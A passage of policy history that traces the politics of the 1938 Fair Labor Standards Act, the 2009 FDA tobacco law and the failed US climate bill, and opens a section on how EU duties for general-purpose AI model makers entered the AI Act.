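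Only six states had ratified the Child Labor Amendment by the end of 1932. Fourteen more ratified it in 1933, when millions of adults were looking for work and children in factories seemed to be holding jobs that parents needed. The total reached 28 in 1937 and never rose again.

### How the Depression reopened the question

In 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let industries write codes of fair competition. Jonathan Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* explains that the government suspended the antitrust laws for these industries, so firms that accepted minimum wages and shorter hours could also compete less with each other. On those terms, even the cotton industry gave up child labour. Its code set a 40-hour week and a minimum weekly wage of $13 in the North and $12 in the South.

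The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the recovery act in May 1935. That year, about 40 per cent of government contractors, with 1.5 million employees, cut wages below the codes' standards or lengthened working hours. Congress responded in 1936 with a law that covered only firms supplying the government. The Court also rejected New York's minimum wage for women by five votes to four, a decision so unpopular that even former president Herbert Hoover thought the justices had gone too far.

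President Franklin Roosevelt won a landslide in November 1936. In February 1937 he proposed adding up to six justices to the Court, and in March the Court upheld Washington State's minimum wage law because one justice, Owen Roberts, had switched sides. Many historians believe Roberts was trying to protect the Court from Roosevelt's plan, though he denied it.

Frances Perkins, who had lobbied for the 54-hour bill in Albany, was now secretary of labor. She had kept a draft law on wages and hours in her desk, and Roosevelt asked her what had happened to "that nice unconstitutional bill". Her lawyers had based it on several constitutional arguments in case the Court rejected one. Roosevelt added a clause against child labour because he thought it would win votes for the rest. Spartacus Educational's *Fair Labor Standards Act* credits Grace Abbott with the idea. She had led the government's Children's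 Bureau and saw a chance to get round the Court. British workers had also used sympathy for children to seek shorter hours for adults, but Roosevelt's bill regulated adults openly.

### Who wanted a federal wage and hour law

Senator Hugo Black of Alabama and Representative William Connery of Massachusetts introduced the bill in May 1937. It proposed a minimum wage of 40 cents an hour, a 40-hour week, a minimum working age of 16, and a five-member board that could adjust the standards for particular industries.

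Northern manufacturers stood to gain from a federal minimum wage because so much low-wage competition came from the South. Figures in Po-Shyan Wu's *Assault on the Low-Wage Economy* (2025) show that the South employed 16 per cent of the country's manufacturing workers in 1937 but paid only about 10 per cent of the wages, which implies that the average southern worker earned roughly 60 per cent of what workers elsewhere did. The South also employed 77 per cent of cotton goods workers and 49 per cent of lumber workers. According to the introduction to Wade Kitchens's *Speech on the Fair Labor Standards Act* (1938), southern opponents pointed out that nearly a fifth of the region's industrial workers earned less than the proposed minimum, compared with fewer than 3 per cent elsewhere. Representative Samuel McReynolds of Tennessee called the bill "a tariff against southern goods".

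The government used the same fact to argue for the bill. Its commissioner of labor statistics, Isador Lubin, told Congress that employers with high standards had to lower them to survive. Grossman mentions business pressure on the committee that held up the bill, so some firms evidently did more than wait to benefit. But most organised business opposed it, including the National Association of Manufacturers. A high-wage company would gain if the law bound its rivals, but it might still dislike federal inspectors.

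The unions disagreed about whether the government should set wages. The American Federation of Labor (AFL), whose members were mostly skilled men, had long supported minimum wages for women and children but not for men. Many of its leaders believed a legal minimum would in practice become a maximum. They also feared a government board would replace bargaining between unions and employers.

Sidney Hillman of the clothing workers had helped Perkins draft the bill. Many of his members earned little and worked in an industry full of cheap competitors, so they could expect to gain directly. He belonged to the new Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), which was breaking away from the AFL to organise whole industries rather than separate crafts. The CIO's leader, John L. Lewis, cared less about the bill because his miners already had better terms. The AFL suspected that a board would favour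 the CIO.

Southern Democrats divided too. Devin Caughey's *Unsolid South* (2018), a study of the region's members of Congress, reports that on 31 July 1937 the Senate voted 51 to 39 against sending the bill back to committee. (Samuel has 48 to 36.) Eleven southern Democrats supported the motion and eight opposed it. If those eight had switched sides, the motion would have passed 47 to 43, and the bill would probably have died. The Senate passed the bill the same day, after excluding work that union contracts already covered.

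### Out of the Rules Committee

In the House of Representatives, the Rules Committee decides which bills reach the floor. Republicans and conservative southern Democrats on the committee refused to release this one, although Grossman thinks the House would easily have passed it. Members can overrule the committee with a discharge petition signed by a majority of the House, or 218 members. Mary Norton of New Jersey, who had taken over the House Labor Committee after Connery's death, collected the last signature on 2 December 1937. Caughey counts only 22 southern Democrats among the signers.

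The AFL then offered its own version, which had no board and set a flat 40 cents an hour and 40 hours a week for workers outside the unions. The House rejected it by 162 votes to 131 and turned to a bill closer to what the CIO wanted. The AFL's president, William Green, sent a telegram asking representatives to return that bill to committee. Voteview, a database of congressional votes, records that they did so on 17 December by 216 to 198, on a motion by Fred Hartley, a New Jersey Republican.

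Twenty-nine of those who had signed the petition voted to send the bill back to committee. If nine of them had voted the other way, the vote would have tied and the motion would have failed. The Louisiana members had promised their support and then withdrew it. People who wanted some kind of law helped to defeat the versions proposed, as had happened in March 1844, when the Commons voted down both a twelve-hour and a ten-hour limit.

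The bill seemed unlikely to pass, but three things changed in the next five months. Labor Department lawyers cut it from 40 pages to ten. In February a national poll found that 67 per cent of the public favoured it, and that more southerners supported it than opposed it. Two southern supporters of Roosevelt won Democratic primaries for the Senate, Lister Hill in Alabama in January and Claude Pepper in Florida in May.

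The unions also moved closer together. A House subcommittee again proposed a wage board, which the AFL and the manufacturers' association both opposed. Samuel quotes Perkins's recollection of the two "fighting cordially on the same side". The full Labor Committee dropped the board from the bill and also left out the lower wage for the South that Robert Ramspeck of Georgia had asked for. The Rules Committee refused, by eight votes to six, to release the bill. This time Green and Lewis both urged the committee to release it.

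Norton's second petition opened at noon on 6 May 1938, three days after Pepper's victory. It had 218 signatures within two hours and twenty minutes, and more members were waiting in the aisles. On 24 May the House rejected a last motion to send the bill back, by 315 votes to 96 according to Voteview, and then passed the bill by 314 to 97.

The primaries are the usual explanation for this reversal, and how quickly members signed the petition after Pepper's win supports it. But only 18 southern Democrats signed, fewer than in December, although some may have been too far back in the queue to sign. Caughey argues that southern support was critical to the bill, but not uniquely so. Rural Democrats from outside the South and Republicans from the industrial Northeast also changed sides at various points, and either group could have defeated the bill.

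### The terms of the act

Negotiators from the two chambers settled the final text, and Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. The limits started low and rose on a timetable written into the act:

| From | Minimum wage per hour | Weekly hours before overtime |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 1938 | 25 cents | 44 |
| 24 October 1939 | 30 cents | 42 |
| 24 October 1940 | 30 cents | 40 |
| 24 October 1945 | 40 cents | 40 |

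The act required employers to pay one and a half times the normal wage for overtime, which gave them a reason to hire more workers instead. It did not limit how long adults could work, whereas the British factory acts had limited women's hours. The minimum age was 16 for most covered work and 18 for dangerous jobs, though children of 14 could do certain kinds of work.

These terms gave several partners something they wanted. The AFL had kept out a powerful board. The CIO got committees for each industry, which could recommend reaching 40 cents sooner, though a Labor Department administrator could only accept or reject their proposals. Southern members got the 25-cent start instead of a separate regional wage, and officials had to consider the South's living costs and freight charges before approving a higher rate. Congress also exempted local shops, most transport workers and some small businesses.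 Members proposed 72 amendments, almost all of which would have weakened the bill.

In the end the act applied to industries with only about a fifth of the country's workers.

### The workers it left out

The largest groups excluded from the act were farm workers and domestic servants. The act covered people who worked in interstate commerce or made goods for it, so a cook in a private house fell outside it without any special clause. A great deal of cotton, fruit and grain crossed state lines, so Congress had to exempt farm workers by name.

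Black workers bore much of the cost of excluding farms, restaurants, nursing homes and other services from the federal minimum wage. Nearly a third of black workers had jobs in these sectors when Congress extended the minimum wage to them in 1966. *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality* (Derenoncourt and Montialoux, 2020) concludes that the extension played a critical part in the sharp fall in the earnings gap between black and white workers in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

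Marc Linder's *Farm Workers and the Fair Labor Standards Act* (1987) argues that the exclusion of farm workers from the 1938 act was racist in purpose. Roosevelt needed southern votes for his reforms, and Linder says southern congressmen made him preserve a plantation system that depended on cheap black labour. Earlier New Deal laws had also left out farm workers, so by 1938 excluding them had become routine. Linder, a lawyer for farm workers, was building a case that courts could use against the exclusion. He admits that there is almost no direct evidence of what Congress intended in this act and relies on the wider pattern.

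The other explanation is that farmers everywhere wanted cheap labour and had the votes to get it. Harold Knutson of Minnesota complained during the debate that no one would work long hours on a farm if he could earn more in town for half the time. Congress also extended the exemption to workers who packed or canned crops near where they were grown, or who made butter and cheese. Wu's figures show that the South had only 14 per cent of the country's cannery workers and 11 per cent of its butter makers, so employers in other regions gained most from this extension. New York's canners had won a similar exemption in 1912.

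These explanations overlap, because a southern planter who wanted cheap labour usually wanted cheap black labour. The food-processing clauses look like the work of farm interests in general. Linder's account of the field-worker exemption is plausible because Roosevelt needed southern votes, but members of Congress from northern and western farm districts would probably have asked for the same exemption, even though they had no plantation system to protect. Nobody had to bargain for it in 1938, because the bill's drafters had already conceded it by leaving farm workers out of the first draft.

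The excluded workers waited decades for coverage. The 1966 law gave the minimum wage to only some farm workers, and Linder reports that in the early 1980s 44 per cent of farm workers were entitled to it. None had a federal right to overtime pay. In 1973 the Senate considered a bill that would have covered domestic workers except babysitters (Voteview). President Richard Nixon vetoed that year's minimum wage bill but signed a nearly identical one in 1974. Poole and Rosenthal suggest in *The Spatial Mapping of Minimum Wage Legislation* (1991) that the Watergate scandal had left him too weak to veto it again.

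### Why members voted as they did

Economists have tested these accounts by comparing the recorded votes of members of Congress with the people and businesses they represented. In *The Political Economy of the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* (1995), Andrew Seltzer examined how concentrated the groups with a stake in the minimum wage were, differences between North and South, and each member's ideology. He found that region had little influence of its own. In his dissertation, *Causes and consequences of American minimum wage legislation, 1911-1947* (1995), the strongest factors were ideology and the share of workers earning less than the proposed minimum. On this view, southerners opposed the bill mainly because the South had so many low-wage employers.

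Seltzer also found that constituents' interests came to matter more relative to ideology as the bill became an election issue. That fits the effect of the 1938 primaries and the House's decision to replace the wage board with a flat rate, which he attributes to objections from interest groups.

Robert Fleck's *Democratic Opposition to the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* (2002) used roll calls and constituency data to examine why Democrats split over the Act. A district with many low-wage workers had many people who would gain from a minimum wage but also employers who would lose, so its representative could reasonably vote either way. Fleck found that the Democratic opponents were mostly southerners partly because so many low-wage workers in the South could not vote. He also saw the House vote as a sign that the coalition that had passed earlier New Deal laws was weakening.

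Seltzer replied that Fleck's own results showed that southern political institutions had little effect. Fleck (2004) objected that Seltzer's conclusion rested on two assumptions Fleck had never made. The first was that turnout, and its correlation with manufacturing, captured the whole southern political system. The second was that southern institutions raised that correlation.

The two men's explanations are hard to separate using votes alone, because low wages and restricted voting occurred in the same places. Caughey's evidence from opinion polls gives Fleck some support. Poorer southern whites favoured minimum wages far more than richer ones did, by as much as 50 percentage points in some polls, and most of the people southern states kept from voting were poor. But enough poorer whites could vote to worry their representatives, which may be why almost half of southern House members supported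 the bill on final passage despite opposition from their region's manufacturers.

Davidson, Davis and Ekelund (1995), in *Political Choice and the Child Labor Statute of 1938*, studied the Senate vote and concluded that private interests had dominated the passage of the child labour rules. Their evidence cannot separate those rules from the rest of the bill, because senators cast a single vote on child labour, wages and hours. Child labour limits had passed Congress easily as a separate bill in 1916. The bargaining of 1937 and 1938 was mostly about adults' pay, and the Supreme Court had struck down the earlier child labour laws.

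### Enforcement and the Court's approval

Earlier state minimum wage laws often had little effect. Seltzer's dissertation found that most of the 28 passed before 1938 set a wage below what employers already paid, carried trivial penalties or went unenforced. Voters liked the principle but did not check the results, so legislators could please them without hurting big business.

The federal act had real effects, though enforcement was limited. Wu reports that the Labor Department received 32,802 complaints in the first year and had 109 inspectors for about 250,000 workplaces, or one for every 2,300. The act allowed fines of up to $10,000 and six months in prison for wilful offenders, but courts rarely imposed them, and inspectors mostly asked employers to pay the wages they owed. Seltzer found that some southern lumber firms avoided the law by selling only within their own state, while others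 broke it.

Stocking manufacturers in the South replaced workers with automatic machines, while the new minimum wage hardly affected tobacco firms because labour was a small part of their costs. Wu compares 1937 with 1939 and finds that manufacturing jobs fell more where more workers had earned less than the minimum. A recession between those years may have hurt low-wage industries more anyway, but the result suggests that the southern opponents were partly right about jobs. Demand for labour during the Second World War soon hid much of the damage.

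Fred Darby, a Georgia lumber manufacturer, challenged the act's constitutionality after the government charged him with breaking it. In United States v. Darby (1941) the Supreme Court, most of whose justices Roosevelt had by then appointed, unanimously upheld the act and overruled Hammer v. Dagenhart. It held that Congress could bar goods from interstate trade because of how a firm had made them, whatever Congress's motive, and could regulate the wages and hours of the people who made them. The reformers thus got their federal child labour law without a constitutional amendment, by nearly the same legal method as in 1916.

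In 1938 the AFL promised to seek changes to the act, but a year later Green said that Congress should leave it alone, and by the mid-1940s the federation was campaigning for a higher minimum wage. The act set that wage in cents, so its opponents could still erode the wage, though not the 40-hour week, by blocking increases while prices rose. Poole and Rosenthal found that Congress passed no increase in any of the ten years between 1938 and 1990 when Republicans controlled at least one chamber. In 1988 dollars, the minimum wage fell from a peak of $5.44 in 1968 to $3.20 in 1988.

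## When leading firms join the reformers: United States tobacco and climate bills, 2009–2010

In the cases so far, some employers supported a law that would bind them, but organised business mostly fought it. In 2009 Congress took up two bills that some of the country's largest companies supported. One would let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines, regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, which sold half the cigarettes in the country, lobbied for it. The other would limit greenhouse gas emissions, and more than two dozen chief executives had helped plan it. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, sponsored both in the House. The tobacco bill passed with large majorities and became law in June 2009. The climate bill passed the House that month by seven votes, but the Senate never voted on it.

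### Why the FDA needed a new law

In 1996 the FDA issued a rule to curb under-age smoking by banning sales to minors and restricting advertising. The agency argued that its powers over drugs and medical devices covered cigarettes because they deliver nicotine, an addictive drug. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that they did not. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) explains that the law allows a drug or device to be sold only if it is safe and effective. Nobody could show that cigarettes were safe, so the FDA's argument would have required it to ban them, which Congress had clearly never wanted.

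The agency therefore needed a new law with a different test. Under the test Congress eventually adopted, the FDA may act if a measure is appropriate for protecting public health, counting the risks and benefits to smokers and non-smokers together. Legislators first drafted this language in 1997 and 1998 for a failed bill to settle the states' lawsuits against the industry. According to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*, the states and the companies then settled for $200 billion instead of $368 billion and left out FDA regulation.

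### What Philip Morris and the health groups wanted

Philip Morris had opposed the 1996 rule, but in 2001 it published a paper asking Congress to let the FDA regulate cigarettes "as cigarettes". It wanted predictable federal standards and a legal way to advertise less harmful products, but it did not want the agency to ban cigarettes or change them so much that adults would no longer enjoy them. The company had been preparing for some time. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* quotes an internal 1999 presentation that called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions, even though the industry was still fighting the FDA in court.

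McDaniel and Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005) examined company documents that the settlement had made public. It concluded that Philip Morris supported regulation partly to repair its public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. The company's market research had found that 63 per cent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. In UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation* (2005), Malone said this was a reason to be cautious about any bill the company could accept.

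The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association led the health groups' lobbying. They blamed tobacco for more than 400,000 deaths a year and wanted the FDA to have broad powers. They thought a weak law would be worse than none, because companies would challenge every new rule in court and use the law as a defense against lawsuits. But the Supreme Court had ensured that regulation could come only through Congress, which had already failed once.

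Lawmakers spent months negotiating a bill that both sides could support. This table compares their aims with the result:

| Issue | Health groups | Philip Morris | The bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning cigarettes | No limits on the FDA's powers | No ban | No ban |
| Cutting nicotine | As far as health requires | Not so far that adults would reject the product | Any cut short of zero |
| Flavours in cigarettes | Many wanted menthol banned too | Keep menthol | Ban on all except menthol and tobacco |
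| Claims of lower risk | Weigh the effect on everyone, including non-smokers | Allow accurate claims to adults | FDA approval, based on evidence; no more "light" or "mild" |

The company also gave up a protection that the industry had regarded as a key requirement. Some earlier bills had barred the FDA from making cigarettes "unacceptable for adult consumption", but this bill dropped the clause. The FDA could therefore order a very large cut in nicotine, as long as some remained. It would first have to consider whether the cut was technically feasible and whether it would create a black market.

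The bill required companies to register, open their factories to inspection every two years and pay fees to cover the costs of regulation. It revived most of the 1996 rule and let states set stricter limits on sales. Companies would need the FDA's approval for a new product unless it was substantially equivalent to one already on sale or only a minor modification. For the first 21 months, a company could start selling a product as soon as it claimed equivalence.

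### The opponents of the deal

R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, which together had about 38 per cent of the cigarette market, opposed the bill. They said they could accept some regulation but wanted a level playing field. The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'* reports that Philip Morris had 50.4 per cent of the market at the end of 2008 and that its Marlboro brand alone outsold everything Reynolds and Lorillard made. An advertising ban would do little harm to Marlboro, which every smoker already knew, and restrictions on new products would make it harder for competitors to catch up. The bill would therefore raise rivals' costs, and Philip Morris, unlike Weyerhaeuser in the spotted owl case, had openly worked for it.

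*Philip Morris Spent $3.9 Million to Lobby Congress* (2009), a post on a tobacco-control blog, gives the company's lobbying spending for the second quarter of 2009. It complains that the health groups had told their supporters they were fighting Big Tobacco when most of the tobacco companies' lobbying supported the bill.

Health advocates disagreed most bitterly over menthol, which the bill exempted from its ban on flavourings. Menthol was by far the most common flavouring, and menthol brands made up more than a quarter of a market worth about $70 billion. More than three-quarters of Black smokers used them, compared with about a quarter of white smokers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the exemption was widely seen as a concession to win Philip Morris's support. In June 2008 seven former US health secretaries asked Congress to ban menthol too, and a Black group withdrew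 its support for the bill over the issue, according to a headline in SourceWatch's *FDA tobacco bill watch*. The sponsors replied that the FDA could still ban menthol if the evidence justified it, and the bill required a scientific committee to study the question. This moved the dispute from Congress to the FDA, which would have to prove the case for a ban.

The House passed the bill in April 2009 by 298 votes to 112 and the Senate in June by 79 to 17. The House accepted the Senate's version by 307 to 97, and President Barack Obama signed it on 22 June.

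Philip Morris's support had not been enough before. A version of the bill passed the Senate in 2004 but failed in the House, and another passed the House in 2008 but never reached a vote in the Senate. The 2008 election then brought in a president who strongly supported the bill and more Democrats to vote for it. The wide final margins suggest that the bill might have passed without the company, but they came after Philip Morris had agreed to the terms. If it had joined Reynolds and Lorillard in opposing the bill, companies with nearly nine-tenths of the market would have been lobbying against it, and some members who voted for the compromise might have voted no.

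### What the FDA did with its powers

The FDA has used its new powers most strictly on e-cigarettes, which had barely reached the market in 2009 and which the agency later brought under the act. It has received more than 25 million applications and rejected millions of them, mainly because the products' sweet flavours appealed to children. Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Three Juul2 Products* (2026) puts the number of authorised products at 48. After six weeks, between 28 and 49 per cent of those using the menthol version of Juul2 had stopped smoking cigarettes. Applying the public health test, the FDA judged that this benefit outweighed the risk of attracting young people.

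It has done much less about menthol cigarettes. The FDA announced a ban in 2022, thirteen years after the act, and soon received more than 150,000 comments. According to *USA* (2026), in the German consumer medicines magazine Gute Pillen – Schlechte Pillen, a National Institutes of Health analysis found that most used ready-made text influenced by the tobacco industry. The sponsors had been right that the agency could act against menthol, but the ban had still not taken effect in October 2026, so the act's exemption for menthol remained in place.

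In May 2026 the FDA loosened its control over e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches. It said it would generally not prioritise enforcement against unauthorised products whose applications were far enough along in review. National Law Review's *FDA's New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026) explains that these products remain illegal, and that only applications made since November 2021 qualify. The agency published the policy without asking for public comment. The Associated Press's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* reports that some enforcement officials learned of it only the night before.

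Reynolds and Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, gave millions of dollars to political committees that supported President Donald Trump and his priorities. Six Democratic senators wrote to both companies, calling this "money well spent", according to Tobacco Reporter's *Senators Press Altria, Reynolds Over Lobbying* (2026). The White House answered that it had acted on recent evidence that the products help adults quit smoking. Brian King of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *With commissioner under pressure, FDA opens door to flavored vapes*, expected the policy to help larger companies more than smaller ones.

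Altria and Reynolds, the two old opponents, have also gone to court on the same side. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports that their subsidiaries are trying to overturn the FDA's rule on reviewing new products. They argue that the agency takes years longer than the law allows while illegal Chinese products flood the market. The FDA (2026) announced in September that it intended to replace the rule, citing a lawsuit in Texas and the growth of the illegal market among its reasons.

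### Did the market leader gain?

Many people expected the 2009 law to protect Philip Morris's lead. *Big Tobacco Could See Big Benefits in FDA Regulations* quotes a Citigroup analyst who thought the law would make the industry more legitimate, and reports predictions that it would force out the small companies that were cutting into the large firms' profits. These were forecasts, and since Philip Morris already had half the cigarette market, even a lasting lead would not show that the law had protected it.

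The evidence from e-cigarettes suggests the opposite. A rule against unapproved products keeps competitors out only if officials enforce it, and by 2026 illegal products in candy and fruit flavours had taken most of an American market worth about $6 billion. Altria was obeying restrictions that its new rivals ignored. In Rogelberg's *Altria CEO says 'responsibility needs to be at the heart' of business* (2026), Altria's chief executive, Sal Mancuso, called for "an even playing field", much as Reynolds had when it opposed Philip Morris's bill. Altria still wants the state to keep its competitors off the market, but also to approve its own products faster.

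### The Climate Action Partnership

The climate bill relied on cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and issues allowances that companies can buy and sell. Suppose two power companies each emit 100 tons a year and the government sets a cap of 160 tons. It gives each company 80 allowances, each good for one ton. The first company can cut its emissions for $10 a ton and the second for $50. If each cut 20 tons, they would spend $1,200 in all. If instead the first company cuts 40 tons and sells its 20 spare allowances to the second for $30 each, the same total reduction costs $400.

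At $30 each, the 160 allowances are worth $4,800, twelve times what the cuts cost. The government can auction them and collect that money, or give them away and choose which companies benefit. Sponsors of a cap-and-trade bill can therefore offer an industry valuable free allowances in return for its support.

Congress had used this method against acid rain in 1990, with the support of the Environmental Defense Fund, the power company executive Jim Rogers and a Republican White House. Emissions fell further and at lower cost than officials had projected. In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) describes how environmental groups tried to repeat this success. In January 2007 the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and several other groups joined with more than two dozen chief executives, including Rogers, to form the US Climate Action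 Partnership. Members paid $100,000 a year and negotiated the details of a bill among themselves.

The environmental groups knew that many Democrats from coal and oil states would vote against any limit on carbon, so they needed Republican votes. They assumed that big companies could win those votes for them. Earlier cap-and-trade bills had attracted some Republicans in the Senate but received 43 votes in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008, well short of 60.

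The partnership published its plan in January 2009. The negotiations that followed, first among its members and then in Congress, were largely about protecting the profits of industries that would have to pay more for energy. Obama's first budget had counted on cap and trade as a major source of revenue, but the bill sponsored by Waxman and Edward Markey would have given away most of the allowances in its early years. It would also have let companies use offsets, paying for emissions cuts elsewhere instead of making their own.

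Skocpol argues that the environmental groups kept making concessions because they needed a deal more than their partners did. A company could help write a favourable bill while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against it, but the groups had to stand by what they had agreed or the partnership would collapse.

### Seven votes in the House and none in the Senate

The House passed the climate bill in late June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, and it would have failed if four supporters had changed sides. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it.

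During the summer recess, activists from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted Democratic members at public meetings over this bill and Obama's health reform. Opponents called the plan "cap and tax" and claimed it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year in energy bills. Supporters had trouble answering because the bill consisted of deals among industries and promised little that a family would notice. In a national poll just before the House vote, only 24 per cent had said they understood what cap and trade meant.

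In the Senate, one attempt at compromise after another failed. John McCain, a Republican who had sponsored some of the earlier bills, withdrew his support. In January 2010 Republicans won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and in April an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, which made it harder to offer oil-state senators concessions for their votes. No Republican senator would support any version of the bill, and in July Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up trying to pass it.

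### Skocpol's explanation and the alternatives

Skocpol bases her explanation on a comparison with health reform, which passed in March 2010. Its supporters had also made deals with industry, but they had Health Care for America Now as well, which brought together unions and community groups in dozens of states and raised $47 million over two years. The group wanted a public insurance plan. When the Senate refused, it dropped that demand but kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest of the bill. In her view, the climate campaign had no comparable organisation to turn to when the deal among insiders failed.

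The climate campaign was well funded. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had a budget of $80 million to $100 million a year. Another campaign, Clean Energy Works, reportedly sent about 200 organisers into 28 states and spent some $50 million on advertising. Skocpol objects that these groups asked people to support action in general and left the details to the negotiators. Clean Energy Works also started only after the House had voted.

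Environmental leaders usually gave her two other explanations. One was that the recession had made the bill impossible. She replied that the House had passed it during the recession and that health reform had passed in the same economy. A weak economy may still have hurt the climate bill more than health reform. The climate bill's opponents could say it would raise everyone's bills and eliminate jobs, while health reformers could tell people that they might soon lose their insurance along with their jobs.

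The other explanation was that Obama had put health reform first and not fought for the climate bill. Skocpol heard almost identical complaints about him from people who had worked on health reform. Obama had also helped find the last House votes for the climate bill, months before he did the same for health reform. When climate campaigners asked for more help in the Senate, his chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them to "get me some Republicans".

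A stronger objection to her account is the filibuster, which lets 41 senators block most bills. She accepts much of this objection, calling the failure unsurprising given the 60-vote requirement and the divisions among Democrats. But even a simple majority would not have been certain. Democrats and their independent allies held 60 seats at the end of 2009, and ten Democrats had voted against the 2003 bill. If ten Democrats had voted no again and no Republican had voted yes, supporters would have needed the vice-president to break a tie.

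Daily Kos' *Nightmare of American politics two exemplary graphs* (2013) puts more of the blame on Republican obstruction. Skocpol also considers the change in the Republican Party pivotal, and links it partly to Fox News' attacks on climate science from 2007 onward. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) says only that those attacks coincided with the shift in Republican voters' opinions.

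This weakens her comparison with health reform. All but one of the House votes for health reform came from Democrats, whom a network of unions and community groups could pressure. That network would have had much less influence over Republican senators who feared conservative voters. Her evidence explains well why the partnership's strategy failed, but it does not show that a climate version of Health Care for America Now would have succeeded in 2010.

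The campaigner Mike Tidwell agreed with her in *Harvard professor has it right* (2013) and argued for a grassroots campaign around "cap and dividend", in which the government sells the allowances and returns the money to citizens. In the example above, the $4,800 would go to the public instead of the two power companies. That would give millions of people a visible reason to defend the law, though it would leave much less to offer an industry in return for its support.

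Bill McKibben, founder of the climate group 350.org, argued in Grist's *Beyond baby steps analyzing the cap and trade flop* that half a health reform still helps people, while a small price on carbon might come too late to do much good. If so, some of the concessions that could have got a climate bill through Congress would have defeated its purpose.

### What the companies' support was worth

Philip Morris could make a deal as a single company with half the market, and its support left the remaining opponents much weaker. The climate partnership's members came from many industries, and their support didn't weaken most of the climate bill's opponents. Some members could also hedge through their trade associations, as an AI company that endorses a bill can.

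The tobacco and climate companies also had different tasks. Versions of the tobacco bill had already passed each chamber once with support from both parties, so Philip Morris only had to help keep a majority together. The climate companies had to build a majority by winning over Republicans, and they persuaded eight in the House and none in the Senate. The costs of the tobacco bill fell on cigarette companies and their customers, while the climate bill would have raised energy prices for almost everyone. In Wilson's terms, the climate bill's costs were widely spread, which gave its opponents a large and receptive audience.

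The environmental groups made concessions but got no law, while the health groups won a law that let a regulator restrict cigarettes without having to ban them. The health groups' main concessions were accepting the menthol exemption and working with a partner that later used its lobbyists and lawyers against part of the system it had helped create. If health officials are right that menthol makes it harder to quit, the exemption has harmed Black smokers most, much as the 1938 wage law harmed farm workers by excluding them to win the votes it needed.

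## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, 2021–2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts legal duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models and offer them in Europe, wherever those companies are based. These models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, and other firms build products on them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, left them out of the bill it proposed in April 2021. Legislators then added duties for the models' makers, who fought most of them, and in November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy also opposed binding rules. The duties passed in a narrower form, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them.

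### How the models got into the bill

The Commission's proposal regulated AI by its use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and set strict requirements for high-risk purposes such as education, employment and policing. A model without a fixed purpose fitted none of these categories. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, cites minutes showing that the Commission saw no need to define such systems "as only high-risk use is regulated".

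Only the Commission can propose an EU law, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains, but the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend and adopt it. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed an Article 52a to exclude general-purpose AI systems from the law unless someone combined them with a high-risk use, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). The article also defined general-purpose AI and brought it into the bill's text for the first time. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described Article 52a to readers worried about the long-term future as the most important of the Council's amendments. The Future of Life Institute, a group that works to reduce the dangers of powerful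 technology, responded to the article with its own drafting suggestions.

France chaired the Council next and took the opposite position, proposing that makers of general-purpose systems check them against a lighter version of the requirements for high-risk systems. Schyns reports that Google complained to the Commission that this "completely shifts the burden" to the makers. Google wanted the duties to fall on companies that adapted a model for a risky task. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which held the chair after France, saying that the law needed no special section on general-purpose AI. In late 2022 the Council agreed to cover these systems but left the Commission to settle the details later.

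By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, the social democrat Brando Benifei and the liberal Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Parliament instead created a separate category, foundation models, whose makers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of models that could generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used to train them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). Parliament approved its version of the Act in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Creative Commons, *European Parliament gives green light to AI Act*, 2023).

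### Who wanted the duties

Members of Parliament from across the political spectrum supported the text. They had spent two years on an AI law and would have found it hard to defend one that did not cover the world's most famous AI product.

Digital-rights and consumer groups worried about harm to the people affected by AI, such as discrimination that a model learns from its training data and passes on to every product built on it. They wanted more than Parliament's text offered. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) quotes Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights as saying that the text covered foundation models only "to a limited extent".

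Authors, publishers and other rights holders had the narrower aim of getting companies to publish a summary of their training data. EU copyright law lets rights holders forbid others to copy their work for commercial data mining, but a novelist who cannot find out whether a company used her book cannot tell whether it respected her wishes. A public summary would help her demand payment or go to court, whatever she thought of AI's other risks.

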